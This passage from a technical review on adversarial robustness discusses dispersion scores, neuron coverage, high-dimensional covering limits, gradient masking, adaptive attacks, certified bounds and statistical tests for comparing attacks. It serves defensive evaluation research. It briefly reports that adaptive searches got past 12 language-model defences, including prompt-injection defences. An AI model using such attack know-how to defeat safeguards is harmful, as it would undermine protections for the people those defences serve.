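Tian and Mao's finding shows that a rising dispersion score can accompany worse robustness on new images, so a defender shouldn't treat higher dispersion as a goal in itself. The finding doesn't contradict the idea that examples should cover more of the latent space, because Tian and Mao measured the scatter around individual images, in pixels, while coverage depends on where the examples from the whole set lie.

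### Why wrong predictions mislead a dispersion score

The Dispersion Score from Xie and colleagues measures another kind of spread, the distance between classes. It was a good indicator of how well a model performs on blurred and noisy images, but not on adversarial ones. Xie and colleagues used the score to assess existing models and didn't try to make any more robust.

The score fails because it groups images by predicted class, and an attack changes the predictions. Suppose 100 cat images lie at −3 on a line and 100 dog images lie at 3, with the decision boundary at 0. The squared distance from each group's centroid to the overall centroid is 9, so the between-class sum B is 200 × 9 = 1,800.

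Heavy blur might move the cats to −1 and the dogs to 1. B falls to 200, a correct sign that the classifier will have more trouble telling them apart. An attack might instead move half the cats to 3 and half the dogs to −3. There are still 100 images in each place, and the classifier labels everything at −3 a cat and everything at 3 a dog. B is still 1,800, although half the predictions are now wrong. If the attack pushes the images further past the boundary, B rises.

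With the true labels, the cats' and dogs' centroids would both be at 0, so B would be zero and the damage would show in the score. But true labels don't always help. If the attack moved every cat to 3 and every dog to −3, the centroids would be 6 units apart again, and B would be back at 1,800 despite an error of 100%.

Xie and colleagues fitted a straight line between the score and the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, then used it to predict the error under PGD attacks of various strengths. The mean squared error of these predictions was 1.359 with predicted labels and 0.483 with true labels. For four other methods, it was between 0.847 and 0.933. The choice of labels may not explain all of the difference between the first two figures, because the version with true labels also normalised the latent vectors.

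The version with true labels was the best of these but still poor. If the errors are fractions between 0 and 1, as the size of the figures suggests, guessing 0.5 every time would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The line fitted to corrupted images doesn't apply to adversarial ones, even with the correct labels.

Xie and colleagues looked for the reason in t-SNE plots, where stronger attacks seemed to push the groups further apart, while stronger corruption brought them together. The plots alone are weak evidence of distance, but the score's failure with predicted labels fits the same explanation. Wide separation between groups of latent vectors can therefore indicate successful attacks rather than a robust model.

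### Neuron coverage and diverse test inputs

Software engineers have had a similar argument about how to test neural networks. In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons.

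A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Together, the 10,000 MNIST test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set could leave much of a network untested.

Neuron coverage differs from coverage of a latent space because it considers each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs are the two coordinates of a latent vector, and a neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds 0.5. The four points of set A, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), activate both neurons, so coverage is 100%. Set C, with two points at (3,0) and two at (−3,0), activates only the first neuron, so coverage is 50%. But a single point at (1,1) would also give 100% coverage, even though one point has no spread.

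Finer versions, which divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach, have the same limitation. If each of the two neurons has ten sections, ten points along a diagonal can reach all 20 sections while occupying only 10 of the 100 squares in the grid.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested neuron coverage by adding a reward for activating more neurons to existing attacks. Increasing coverage exposed fewer defects, made the inputs less natural and biased the predictions more towards particular classes. They concluded that increasing neuron coverage may not be a meaningful objective when generating tests.

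This experiment is useful because it changes coverage deliberately, whereas many others only test for a correlation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because an attack that must also activate more neurons may find fewer defects simply because it is optimized less for fooling the model.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing hardening, because they retrained models on examples from a method that seeks higher coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the models' quality didn't improve in line with coverage and that the coverage-seeking method was less effective than PGD. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests a similar result.

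*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that neuron coverage seemed useful at first because methods that sought higher coverage also searched for adversarial examples, and that search probably found most of the faults. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples occurred throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, so a search could find them almost anywhere. Hardening presents the same difficulty, because an attack that reaches more of the latent space may also differ in strength or in the changes it makes.

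The diversity of test inputs may be a better guide than neuron coverage to how many faults a test set finds. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several diversity measures with neuron coverage and related measures, using four image datasets and five models. Geometric diversity had the strongest relationship with the number of faults found and was faster to compute than the coverage measures.

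Geometric diversity represents each input as a vector and measures the volume the vectors span. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix V, the score is the determinant of VVᵀ, which is the squared volume. The score is 1 for the points (1,0) and (0,1). It is 0 for (3,0) and (−3,0), even though they are much further apart, because both lie on one line through the origin. Duplicates also give a score of 0, so copying examples can't raise the score, although it can raise a sum of distances.

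The score has its own drawbacks. Moving the second pair up by one unit, to (3,1) and (−3,1), raises the score from 0 to 36 without changing the distance between the points. The score is also always zero when there are more examples than coordinates, so an evaluator with thousands of adversarial examples and 768 coordinates would have to score smaller batches.

The result about faults is also indirect, because a neural network has no faulty line of code and researchers have to decide when two misclassified images reveal the same fault. If they group similar images and count each group as one fault, a more varied test set will tend to reveal more faults partly because of how they are counted. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* lists fault estimation as an area for improvement.

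Finding more faults also doesn't guarantee that training on them will fix more. A varied test set might reveal ten faults with one example each, which could be too few for the model to learn from, while training on a narrower set with a hundred examples of one fault might fix it completely.

The dispute over coverage has continued. Researchers have since proposed a layer-by-layer criterion that accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically reviewed it in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*.

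### Which causes did the experiments separate?

Examples from different attacks can differ in number, strength, direction and spread, and any of these could affect the model trained on them. The table shows how the training experiments dealt with each. "Limit" is the largest change that the attack may make. It is only a rough guide to strength, because some attacks use the same limit more effectively than others.

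| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Number of examples | Limit on changes | Direction of changes | Spread measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | Attacks and source detectors | Fixed share | Fixed | Varied with the source | No |
| Bostani and colleagues, first test | Number of examples | Varied | Fixed | Same attack, but not measured | No |
| Bostani and colleagues, second test | Limit on changes | Fixed share | Varied | Same attack, but not measured | No |
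| Tian and Mao | Length of training and weight decay | Fixed | Fixed | Became more varied | Around single images, in pixels |

Serrano and colleagues offer the best evidence that the variety of training examples has an effect beyond their number. But they also changed the kind of attack, and didn't check whether examples from several attacks were further apart in any detector's latent space. PGD and FPBA images could occupy the same regions, or a single attack's images could already be as spread out as the mixture.

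Tian and Mao measured spread, and their results help separate its effect from that of distance. The altered images moved closer to their originals as the gap in robustness grew, so larger changes can't explain the gap. But the directions of the changes also became more varied, so the experiments don't show whether spread would matter if the directions stayed the same.

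## Why can a model stay vulnerable where the examples look well spread?

Even a widely spread set of adversarial examples leaves out nearly all the inputs that an attacker could try, and a model hardened on the set can still fail on any of them. Someone who infers robustness from spread is relying on an argument like this:

1. The original model misclassified every example in the set.
2. The examples are far apart in its latent space.
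3. After training on them, the model classifies them all correctly.
4. Therefore the model is robust.

The first three statements can be true and the fourth false. A model is robust at an input x, whose true class is y, only if

F(x′) = y for every allowed change of x into x′.

A model is robust only if no allowed change fools it, but the adversarial examples show only where one attack succeeded. Even if the hardened model classifies 10,000 of them correctly, it isn't robust if a single new synonym fools it. Wide spacing between the examples doesn't rule this out, because distances don't measure the model's predictions on the inputs in between.

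A limit on how fast the model's scores can change would fill this gap. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m at some example, and the margin can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance in the feature space. The prediction then stays the same within a distance of m/L. With m = 2 and L = 10, the model is also correct within 0.2 units of each correctly classified example, provided that the true class doesn't change there. If such balls covered the whole vulnerable region, the model would classify all of it correctly. The argument therefore requires an example within a small distance of every point in the region, which spread doesn't guarantee.

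### Two calculations

Suppose a model has a weak region, and each example from an attack has a probability of 0.001 of landing in it. The chance that 1,000 independent examples all miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

It takes about 3,000 examples to bring the chance of missing a given region of this size below 5%. If there are ten such separate regions, 1,000 examples have about a 1% chance of reaching all ten. If those 1,000 examples are clumped into 100 groups of near-copies, the chance of missing a given region rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

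An adversary can find a vulnerable region in fewer tries by searching for it than by sampling at random. TextFooler, which uses the model's output probabilities to guide its search, may need only a few dozen queries to reach a region that random changes would hit once in 1,000 tries. The chance of reaching the region also depends on the kinds of changes the attack makes. If only synonyms lead there, an attack that only misspells words won't find it.

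The number of examples needed for full coverage also grows exponentially with dimension. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ. Covering a ball with balls of half its radius therefore takes at least 2ᵈ of them, and more in practice because they have to overlap. This lower bound is 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and 1,048,576 in twenty. A set of 10,000 examples can't cover a ball this way in 14 or more dimensions.

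A larger radius doesn't help much in a wide layer. In 768 dimensions, covering a ball with balls of 90% its radius would still take more than 10³⁵ of them.

### Do the data occupy fewer dimensions?

A defender can argue that real inputs don't fill the latent space. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. If the latent vectors of real sentences or images also lie on a surface with few intrinsic dimensions, the adversarial examples only need to cover that surface.

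Measurements partly support this reply. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16 for one network's 512-number representations of faces and 19 for another network's representations of general images. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that the intrinsic dimension in trained networks was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in a layer. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, found that the intrinsic dimension of the images themselves was also far smaller than their number of pixels. But covering a ball with balls of half its radius would still take at least 65,536 of them in 16 dimensions and 524,288 in 19.

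The true dimensions may also be higher than estimated. Common estimators compare each point's distances to its nearest neighbours. If points are scattered evenly in d dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.0009 in 768, so small errors change the estimate a lot when d is large. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that such estimates fall far below the true value in high dimensions.

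Schulte and Rügamer also found a contradiction in the published results. Most network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and such a map can't increase intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates of it usually rise over a network's early layers, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

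Intrinsic dimension is of little use for text. A language model with a fixed vocabulary can produce only finitely many vectors from texts of limited length, and a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of zero. Covering that set can still be impossible in practice, since 30,000 word pieces in 20 positions allow more than 10⁸⁹ sequences.

### Attacks leave the surface

A bigger problem with the reply is that an attacker can move inputs off the surface where the data lie. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers an attacker who can start at any point on the surface and move up to a distance ε in any direction. To be robust, a model has to classify every point within ε of the surface correctly, and these points form a tube with as many dimensions as the surrounding space.

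Take a flat square sheet with sides of 10 units in a 768-dimensional space. A grid of 64 balls of radius 1 is enough to cover the sheet. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's lower bound, covering everything within 1 unit of the sheet takes at least

(768 / 2π) × 10² ≈ 12,200

balls of the same size. They also proved that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube that such balls cover approaches zero as the number of extra dimensions grows.

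The result about adversarial training applies to a model that is guaranteed to be right only inside balls around its training points and may do anything elsewhere. Real networks often generalise beyond these balls, so the result limits what the examples can guarantee but doesn't predict how often a network will fail. The tube may also overstate the risk for text and malware, where many directions lead to no realistic input.

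Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also constructed a case with two parallel k-dimensional sheets, one for each class. For the same guarantee, the ball-based model needed at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. When k is 20, that is at least 1,024 times as many. So the same examples can be enough to make one kind of model robust but far too few for another, and a dispersion score computed from the examples can't show the difference.

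### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured, for each CIFAR-10 class, the region of images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled this region by starting from random pixels and following the network's gradient until the probability was high enough. They measured distances and dimensions in the input space, which has 3,072 coordinates, not in a latent layer.

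One of their measures was the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

It equals D if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. It is about 37 for the layer in the section on dispersion, which has a variance of 100 in each of three coordinates and 1 in each of the other 765.

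The participation ratio was about 10 for natural images of one class, but about 3,060 for the region that a standard network confidently assigned to that class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension and people would not recognise most images in the region as members of the class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. Even for the most robust networks, the region's participation ratio was about 250, while an estimator based on nearest neighbours gave a dimension of about 150.

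If these figures are roughly right, the low dimension of the data gives a defender little reassurance, because the inputs that a network gets wrong extend in hundreds or thousands of directions around the data. In a toy model by Salvatore and colleagues, a random point tends to be closer to a region as the region's dimension rises.

The correlation is weaker evidence that high dimension causes vulnerability. The samples started as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a small change to the noise is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, most of that variation remains and the measured dimension is high. The dimension may therefore partly measure how easy the network is to fool.

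### Many inputs, one latent vector

Different inputs can also have nearly the same latent vector. If a network maps 3,072 pixel values to 512 latent coordinates, then wherever the mapping is smooth, a tiny change to the image in any of at least 2,560 independent directions causes almost no change in the latent vector.

Salvatore and colleagues found an extreme case in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared latent space. They searched for images whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural images typically reach only about 0.3 with vague captions. The resulting images looked like noise, and their participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528 input dimensions. Their vectors weren't identical, since a similarity of 0.6 allows an angle of 53 degrees from the caption's vector, but widely varied images ended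 up in one part of the latent space.

Inputs with the same latent vector get the same prediction, so one example can represent them all as long as the model doesn't change. Hardening changes the model and can give those inputs different latent vectors. For example, a review might have the same latent vector whether "heart" is misspelled as "herat" or "haert". If training on the "herat" version corrects its prediction, the "haert" version may still be misclassified. A part of the latent space that looked covered before training can therefore contain inputs that fool the hardened model.

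### Retraining changes the map

Hardening can also outdate a map of the clean model's latent space, and the hardened model's weak region may include inputs that the clean model classified correctly.

*Less is More* (2025) shows that training can reshape a latent space mainly around data similar to the training examples. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 dialogue examples and estimated the intrinsic dimension around each word piece's last-layer vector before and after. On unseen dialogues from the same dataset, the average estimate fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles it barely changed, with differences of 0.08 and 0.1.

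This was ordinary language training, and hardening may have a different effect. If the effect is similar, the map will become outdated fastest around the adversarial examples, where the defender most needs it. The small changes in local dimension elsewhere don't show that the vectors there stayed in place, because a whole neighbourhood can move without changing its local dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also criticise this estimator, but a clear change in its estimates for the same texts does show that the distances between neighbours changed.

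Adversarial training also changes the shape of the decision boundary, which Paiton and colleagues found was flatter afterward. Even an evaluator who had covered the old boundary perfectly would have to search the new one.

### Random noise can miss nearly everything

Testing random changes in all directions can work poorly, even though it might avoid the biases of any one attack, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based attack fooled the networks on about 90% of the test images. For each vulnerable image, the researchers then tried 2,000 random changes, each no larger than a chosen multiple of the smallest adversarial change they had found.

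| Maximum size of the noise, relative to the adversarial change | Vulnerable test images that any of the 2,000 changes revealed (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17 |
| 5 times | 2.57 |
| 10 times | 40.57 |

On ImageNet, whose images have many more pixels, noise up to ten times as large revealed only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another (medians over the pairs of classes).

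Geometry explains most of this. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and 1 unit from the input, and a random change in 3,072 dimensions has length 5. The component of that change toward the boundary has a standard deviation of 5/√3,072, or about 0.09. Crossing the boundary would take a component 11 standard deviations above average, which has a probability below 1 in 10²⁷. The networks failed far more often than that, so their boundaries can't all be flat, but random changes still missed most of the weaknesses.

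The 2,000 changes point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they are about as widely spread as a test set can be. Most of them aren't adversarial examples, since they don't fool the model, but they show that a test can cover many directions and still miss one in which the model is vulnerable. Sutton and colleagues also found that training on noise didn't significantly reduce vulnerability and caused a large drop in accuracy.

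### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

A small, tightly clumped set of examples is just as hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the attack used too few steps or the wrong step size. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists both among the common ways to overestimate a defence.

Another cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer guide an attack towards the boundary. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots that often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. Because computer arithmetic has limited precision, their gradients came out as zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow, although the model can be as vulnerable as before. Changing the quantity the attack maximises solved the problem.

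*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes. One of them, Hyperprior, performed well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence. Its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker approximated those gradients or used none. Another defence, which reconstructs more realistic images, kept most of its accuracy under the same tests. An evaluator who plotted only the examples from the first type of attack might have concluded that Hyperprior had few weak spots.

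### Adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks give better evidence of robustness. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) attributes the standard definition to Carlini and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. By that standard, a test with only older attacks does not establish robustness. For a hardened text classifier, an adaptive attacker would search for new adversarial examples on the hardened model itself and try changes that its training left out, such as inserted sentences.

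Researchers insist on this because many earlier defences have failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and that researchers got around all seven. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the further defences they examined. Defences for language models have since failed too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined several kinds of adaptive search, which got past 12 defences according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

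*The Attacker Moves Second* also concludes that hardening a model on a fixed set of precomputed examples fails quickly under adaptive attack, while generating new examples throughout training has given meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. A precomputed set would still be fixed if its examples were more widely spread.

Adaptive testing can't prove robustness either. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack may exist. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. *TriShieldRAG* describes its attacker as adaptive but minimal and makes no claim about the worst case.

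### Certified bounds

A certified bound guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the prediction for an input. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well a set of test examples covers the region around that input.

One approach builds the network so that its scores can change only at a limited rate, which supplies the missing premise in the argument above. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius of the guarantee as

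r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

Sutton and colleagues warn that noise-based methods may need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is a serious problem for finding the original classifier's failures. It matters less for a smoothing certificate, which concerns the majority vote and doesn't depend on finding a failure.

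Smoothing has other limits:

- The guarantee is probabilistic. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the rate of false certificates at typically below 0.1%, and adds that the cost of the computation has confined most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.
- The underlying model usually has to train on noisy inputs. Without this, certified accuracy drops sharply, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
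- The certified radius is often smaller than changes that people can't see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

A certificate can also cover the wrong changes. Replacing "poorly" with "faintly" may move a review's input vector well beyond the certified radius, even though a reader would still call the review negative. A guarantee for text or malware has to cover the edits an attacker can make.

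For the same model, inputs and allowed changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack (apart from the small chance of a false certificate). In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), certified accuracy was below measured robustness in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the measured figure counted only inputs that the model had originally classified correctly.

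### Using the diagnostics to direct a search

Dispersion scores and t-SNE plots are more useful for planning the next attack than for judging the model. If an attack succeeds on 900 different reviews but its examples fall into a few clumps, it is probably making much the same change each time. The evaluator then has a reason to add an attack that works differently.

An evaluator could use an uncovered area to decide where to search, by running a stronger attack on clean reviews whose latent vectors are close to that area. If the attack succeeds, the new example is a real weakness even if the plot was distorted, and running the model on it will confirm this. If the attack fails, the area may contain no realistic inputs, or the attack may still be too weak.

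## How can two attacks be compared fairly?

TextFooler's higher dispersion scores could mean that its examples are further apart, or only that there are more of them. To tell which, a researcher can run both attacks on the same reviews, compare equal numbers of adversarial examples, and measure their dispersion relative to that of the original reviews. The steps below use TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but they work for any two attacks on the same classifier.

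### Matching the examples

1. Run both attacks on the same correctly classified reviews, using the same clean model, because the reviews bring their own spread.
2. Keep only the reviews on which both attacks succeed, with one example per attack for each review. The counts are then equal, and neither attack starts from a more varied set.
3. Compute the mean distance to the centroid separately for each attack and each class. Pooling the classes would add the gap between them to the score.
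4. Divide each mean by the same figure for the unaltered versions of those reviews. A ratio of 1.2 means that the attack left the reviews 20% more dispersed than it found them. The ratio also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the latent space.
5. Repeat the calculation at several layers, chosen in advance, because an attack can lead at one layer and trail at another.
6. Repeat everything with several classifiers trained from different random starting weights, and run the attacks afresh on each. One classifier can't show whether the result depends on an accident of training.

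In their experiments on artificial functions, Gibson and colleagues similarly normalised spread by dividing it by the spread of a reference set, and they repeated the experiments with 30 random seeds. Fewer than 30 classifiers may be enough here, but with very few, one attack could score higher on all of them by chance. If two attacks were equal, this would happen one time in 16 with five classifiers and one time in 128 with eight.

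Equal counts matter even for the mean distance, because the centroid is the average of the same examples and is therefore slightly too close to them. *Multivariate homogeneity of groups dispersions (variances)*, which documents part of vegan, a statistics package for ecologists, gives a correction factor of √(n / (n − 1)), where n is the number of examples in the group. The correction is about 5% for 10 examples and 0.05% for 1,000, so it matters mainly for small groups of unequal size.

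The second step discards the reviews that only one attack could alter successfully, and those may be where TextFooler reaches new parts of the latent space. The researcher should also report each attack's success rate and repeat the comparison on equal-sized random samples of all its successes. If TextFooler leads only in this second comparison, its advantage comes from succeeding on a wider range of reviews, not from how it moves each one.

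### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A misspelling attack and a synonym attack both start from the same 20 positive reviews.

| | Misspelling attack | Synonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successful examples | 10 | 17 |
| Sum of distances to the centroid | 60 | 102 |
| Mean distance | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean distance, 8 reviews where both succeeded | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean distance, unaltered versions of those 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
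| Ratio to the unaltered versions | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The synonym attack's raw sum is 70% higher, about the same gap as Dyrmishi and colleagues found for positive film reviews. The whole gap comes from the seven extra successes, because both attacks increased the dispersion of the eight shared reviews by 20%.

With only eight pairs, the means could be equal by coincidence, so the researcher needs to estimate how large a true difference would be consistent with the data.

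### The ecologists' test

Ecologists often want to know whether one group of observations varies more than another, for example whether the mix of coral species differed more from place to place in one year than in the next. Anderson (2006) introduced a test for this in *Distance-Based Tests for Homogeneity of Multivariate Dispersions*, and it is well suited to dispersion scores. The test measures each observation's distance to the centre of its group, then checks whether the average distance differs between groups.

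Let dᵢⱼ be the distance of observation j in group i from that group's centroid. With k groups, N observations in total and nᵢ in group i, the statistic is

F = [sum of nᵢ(d̄ᵢ − d̄)² over the groups / (k − 1)] / [sum of (dᵢⱼ − d̄ᵢ)² over all observations / (N − k)],

where d̄ᵢ is the mean distance in group i and d̄ is the mean over all observations. The numerator measures how much the group means differ, and the denominator measures how much distances vary within the groups. If one group has distances of 4, 5 and 6 and the other has 6, 7 and 8, the numerator is 6, the denominator is 1 and F is 6.

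PRIMER-e's *2.3 Multivariate Levene's test (Bumpus' sparrows)*, from a guide to statistical software for ecologists, applies the test to 49 sparrows caught in a storm. Biologists had predicted that the birds that died would vary more in body measurements than the survivors. The mean distance to the centroid was 2.23 for the 21 that died and 1.73 for the 28 that survived, with F = 3.87 and a borderline p-value of 0.055. Summing the distances instead of averaging them would have reversed the ranking, because the total is 48.4 for the survivors (28 × 1.73) and 46.8 for the birds that died (21 × 2.23).

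The p-value can come from a standard table or from a permutation procedure, which Gijbels and Omelka (2012), in *Testing for homogeneity of multivariate dispersions using dissimilarity measures*, set out in three steps:

1. Subtract each group's centre from its observations, leaving what statisticians call residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the groups at random.
3. Find the new centres, measure the distances to them and recompute F.

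After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share in which F was at least as large as in the real data. The first step is necessary because, as PRIMER-e's *2.5 P-values by permutation* explains, shuffling the original observations would mix groups with different centres. The distance between the centres would then count as spread within the groups. This could happen with two attacks that push reviews to different places.

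The permutation version doesn't require normally distributed distances, but it does assume that the observations are independent and that the residuals would be interchangeable if the groups were equally dispersed. Boos and Brownie (2004), in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*, point out that subtracting estimated centres makes the second assumption only approximately true, so the p-value is also approximate.

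The test has a known weakness with groups of unequal size. In Gijbels and Omelka's simulations, the version with centroids and tabulated p-values gave slightly too many false positives when the groups were the same size and considerably too many when they weren't. Permutation removed most of the excess, leaving about half a percentage point to one point in small or unequal groups. Their own alternative uses the average distance between pairs of observations in the same group, so the statistic can be computed without a centre. With permutation, its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level in every situation they tried. For Euclidean distances, they recommend comparing the logarithms of these averages.

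Statisticians disagree about which centre to measure dispersion from. PRIMER-e's *2.6 Test based on medians* recommends centroids with permutation, citing Anderson's simulations. The R package vegan switched its default to the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations, after a user noticed that the centroid version gave too many false positives. The median is the safer choice for adversarial examples, because a few extreme ones can pull the centroid towards them.

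PRIMER-e's *2.10 Small sample sizes* suggests caution below 10 observations per group and avoiding the test below 5, so the invented comparison would be doubtful. Group size is less of a concern with hundreds of examples per attack. Scikit-bio implements Anderson's procedure in Python, and vegan implements it in R.

A statistical test comparing two attacks should run on the latent vectors, not on t-SNE coordinates. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* reports that biostatisticians advise against running statistical tests on data after dimensionality reduction.

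### Allowing for the pairs

The matched examples violate the independence assumption of Anderson's test. If "poorly executed comedy" is far from the centroid, its misspelled version and its synonym version probably are too. The test treats this shared variation as noise, which can hide a real difference between the attacks.

Suppose each attack has 600 examples whose distances to the centroid have a standard deviation of 2. If the examples were independent, the standard error of the difference in means would be

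2 × √(2 / 600) ≈ 0.12.

If the two distances for the same review have a correlation of 0.8, the correct figure is

2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) / 600) ≈ 0.05.

A difference of 0.15 would look like chance in the first calculation, but is nearly three standard errors in the second.

A permutation test can keep each review's two examples paired. The researcher centres each attack's examples, then swaps each review's two residuals with probability one half. Repeating the random swaps and recomputing the difference in mean distance each time shows how large a difference chance would produce.

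A bootstrap interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the difference might be. To see how much the result varies, the researcher draws reviews from the data at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each review is drawn together with its unaltered vector and both adversarial vectors. The researcher then recomputes the centroids and the two ratios, records the difference between the ratios, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval.

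Boos and Brownie distinguish bootstrapping for an interval from bootstrapping for a test. A test requires samples that simulate equally dispersed groups, so they are drawn from the pooled residuals. Samples for an interval are drawn from the original observations to reflect the groups as they are.

In the invented comparison, suppose the eight distances to the centroid are 5, 7, 6, 4, 8, 6, 5 and 7 for the misspelling attack and 6, 6, 7, 4, 7, 5, 6 and 7 for the synonym attack. Subtracting the first set from the second gives 1, −1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 1 and 0, with a mean of zero. If the centroids barely move between samples, the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, or 10% of the mean distance either way. The data are compatible with equal spread or with moderately wider spread for either attack. With 800 pairs that varied as much, the interval would shrink to about 1% either way, and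 the researcher could fairly say that the two attacks are equally dispersed.

If an attack produced several versions of each review, the researcher would draw all versions of a review together, because treating them as separate observations would make the interval too narrow. The interval also describes only one trained classifier, so the researcher should show a separate interval for each classifier.

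### A plot that readers can check

A single t-SNE run should include the unaltered reviews and both attacks' examples, because separate runs don't share a scale or position. Each matched review contributes three dots, one for the unaltered text and one for each attack's example, so both attacks have the same number of dots on the plot.

The researcher should then vary the perplexity and the random seed and show more than one result. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried 25 combinations but printed only one plot per use case and commented on the others. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* suggests a way to choose several plots impartially. The method aligns each plot with a reference plot, measures how much the two differ, and displays examples at even steps from the most to the least different.

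Plots can agree across seeds and still be misleading. In the same paper, 1,000 runs of UMAP on a plain three-dimensional Gaussian cloud gave nearly identical plots, all with dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run reduced the problem without greatly changing the quality of the plots on average. The paper tested only UMAP, so t-SNE may need a different amount of noise. Another option is to drop a random tenth of the reviews before each run, which leaves the vectors unaltered.

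Varying the data matters most when the starting layout is fixed. Valentim and colleagues started each t-SNE run from a PCA layout, as many researchers do. A new seed may change very little in that case, so their ten different splits of the test images were a better check than new seeds would have been.

A fidelity score tells readers how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods. The two most common are trustworthiness, which falls when the plot creates false neighbours, and continuity, which falls when it separates true ones. *Data-driven characterization of molecular phenotypes across heterogeneous sample collections* compares them to precision and recall. For N points and neighbourhoods of k points,

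trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × (sum of r(i, j) − k over all false neighbours).

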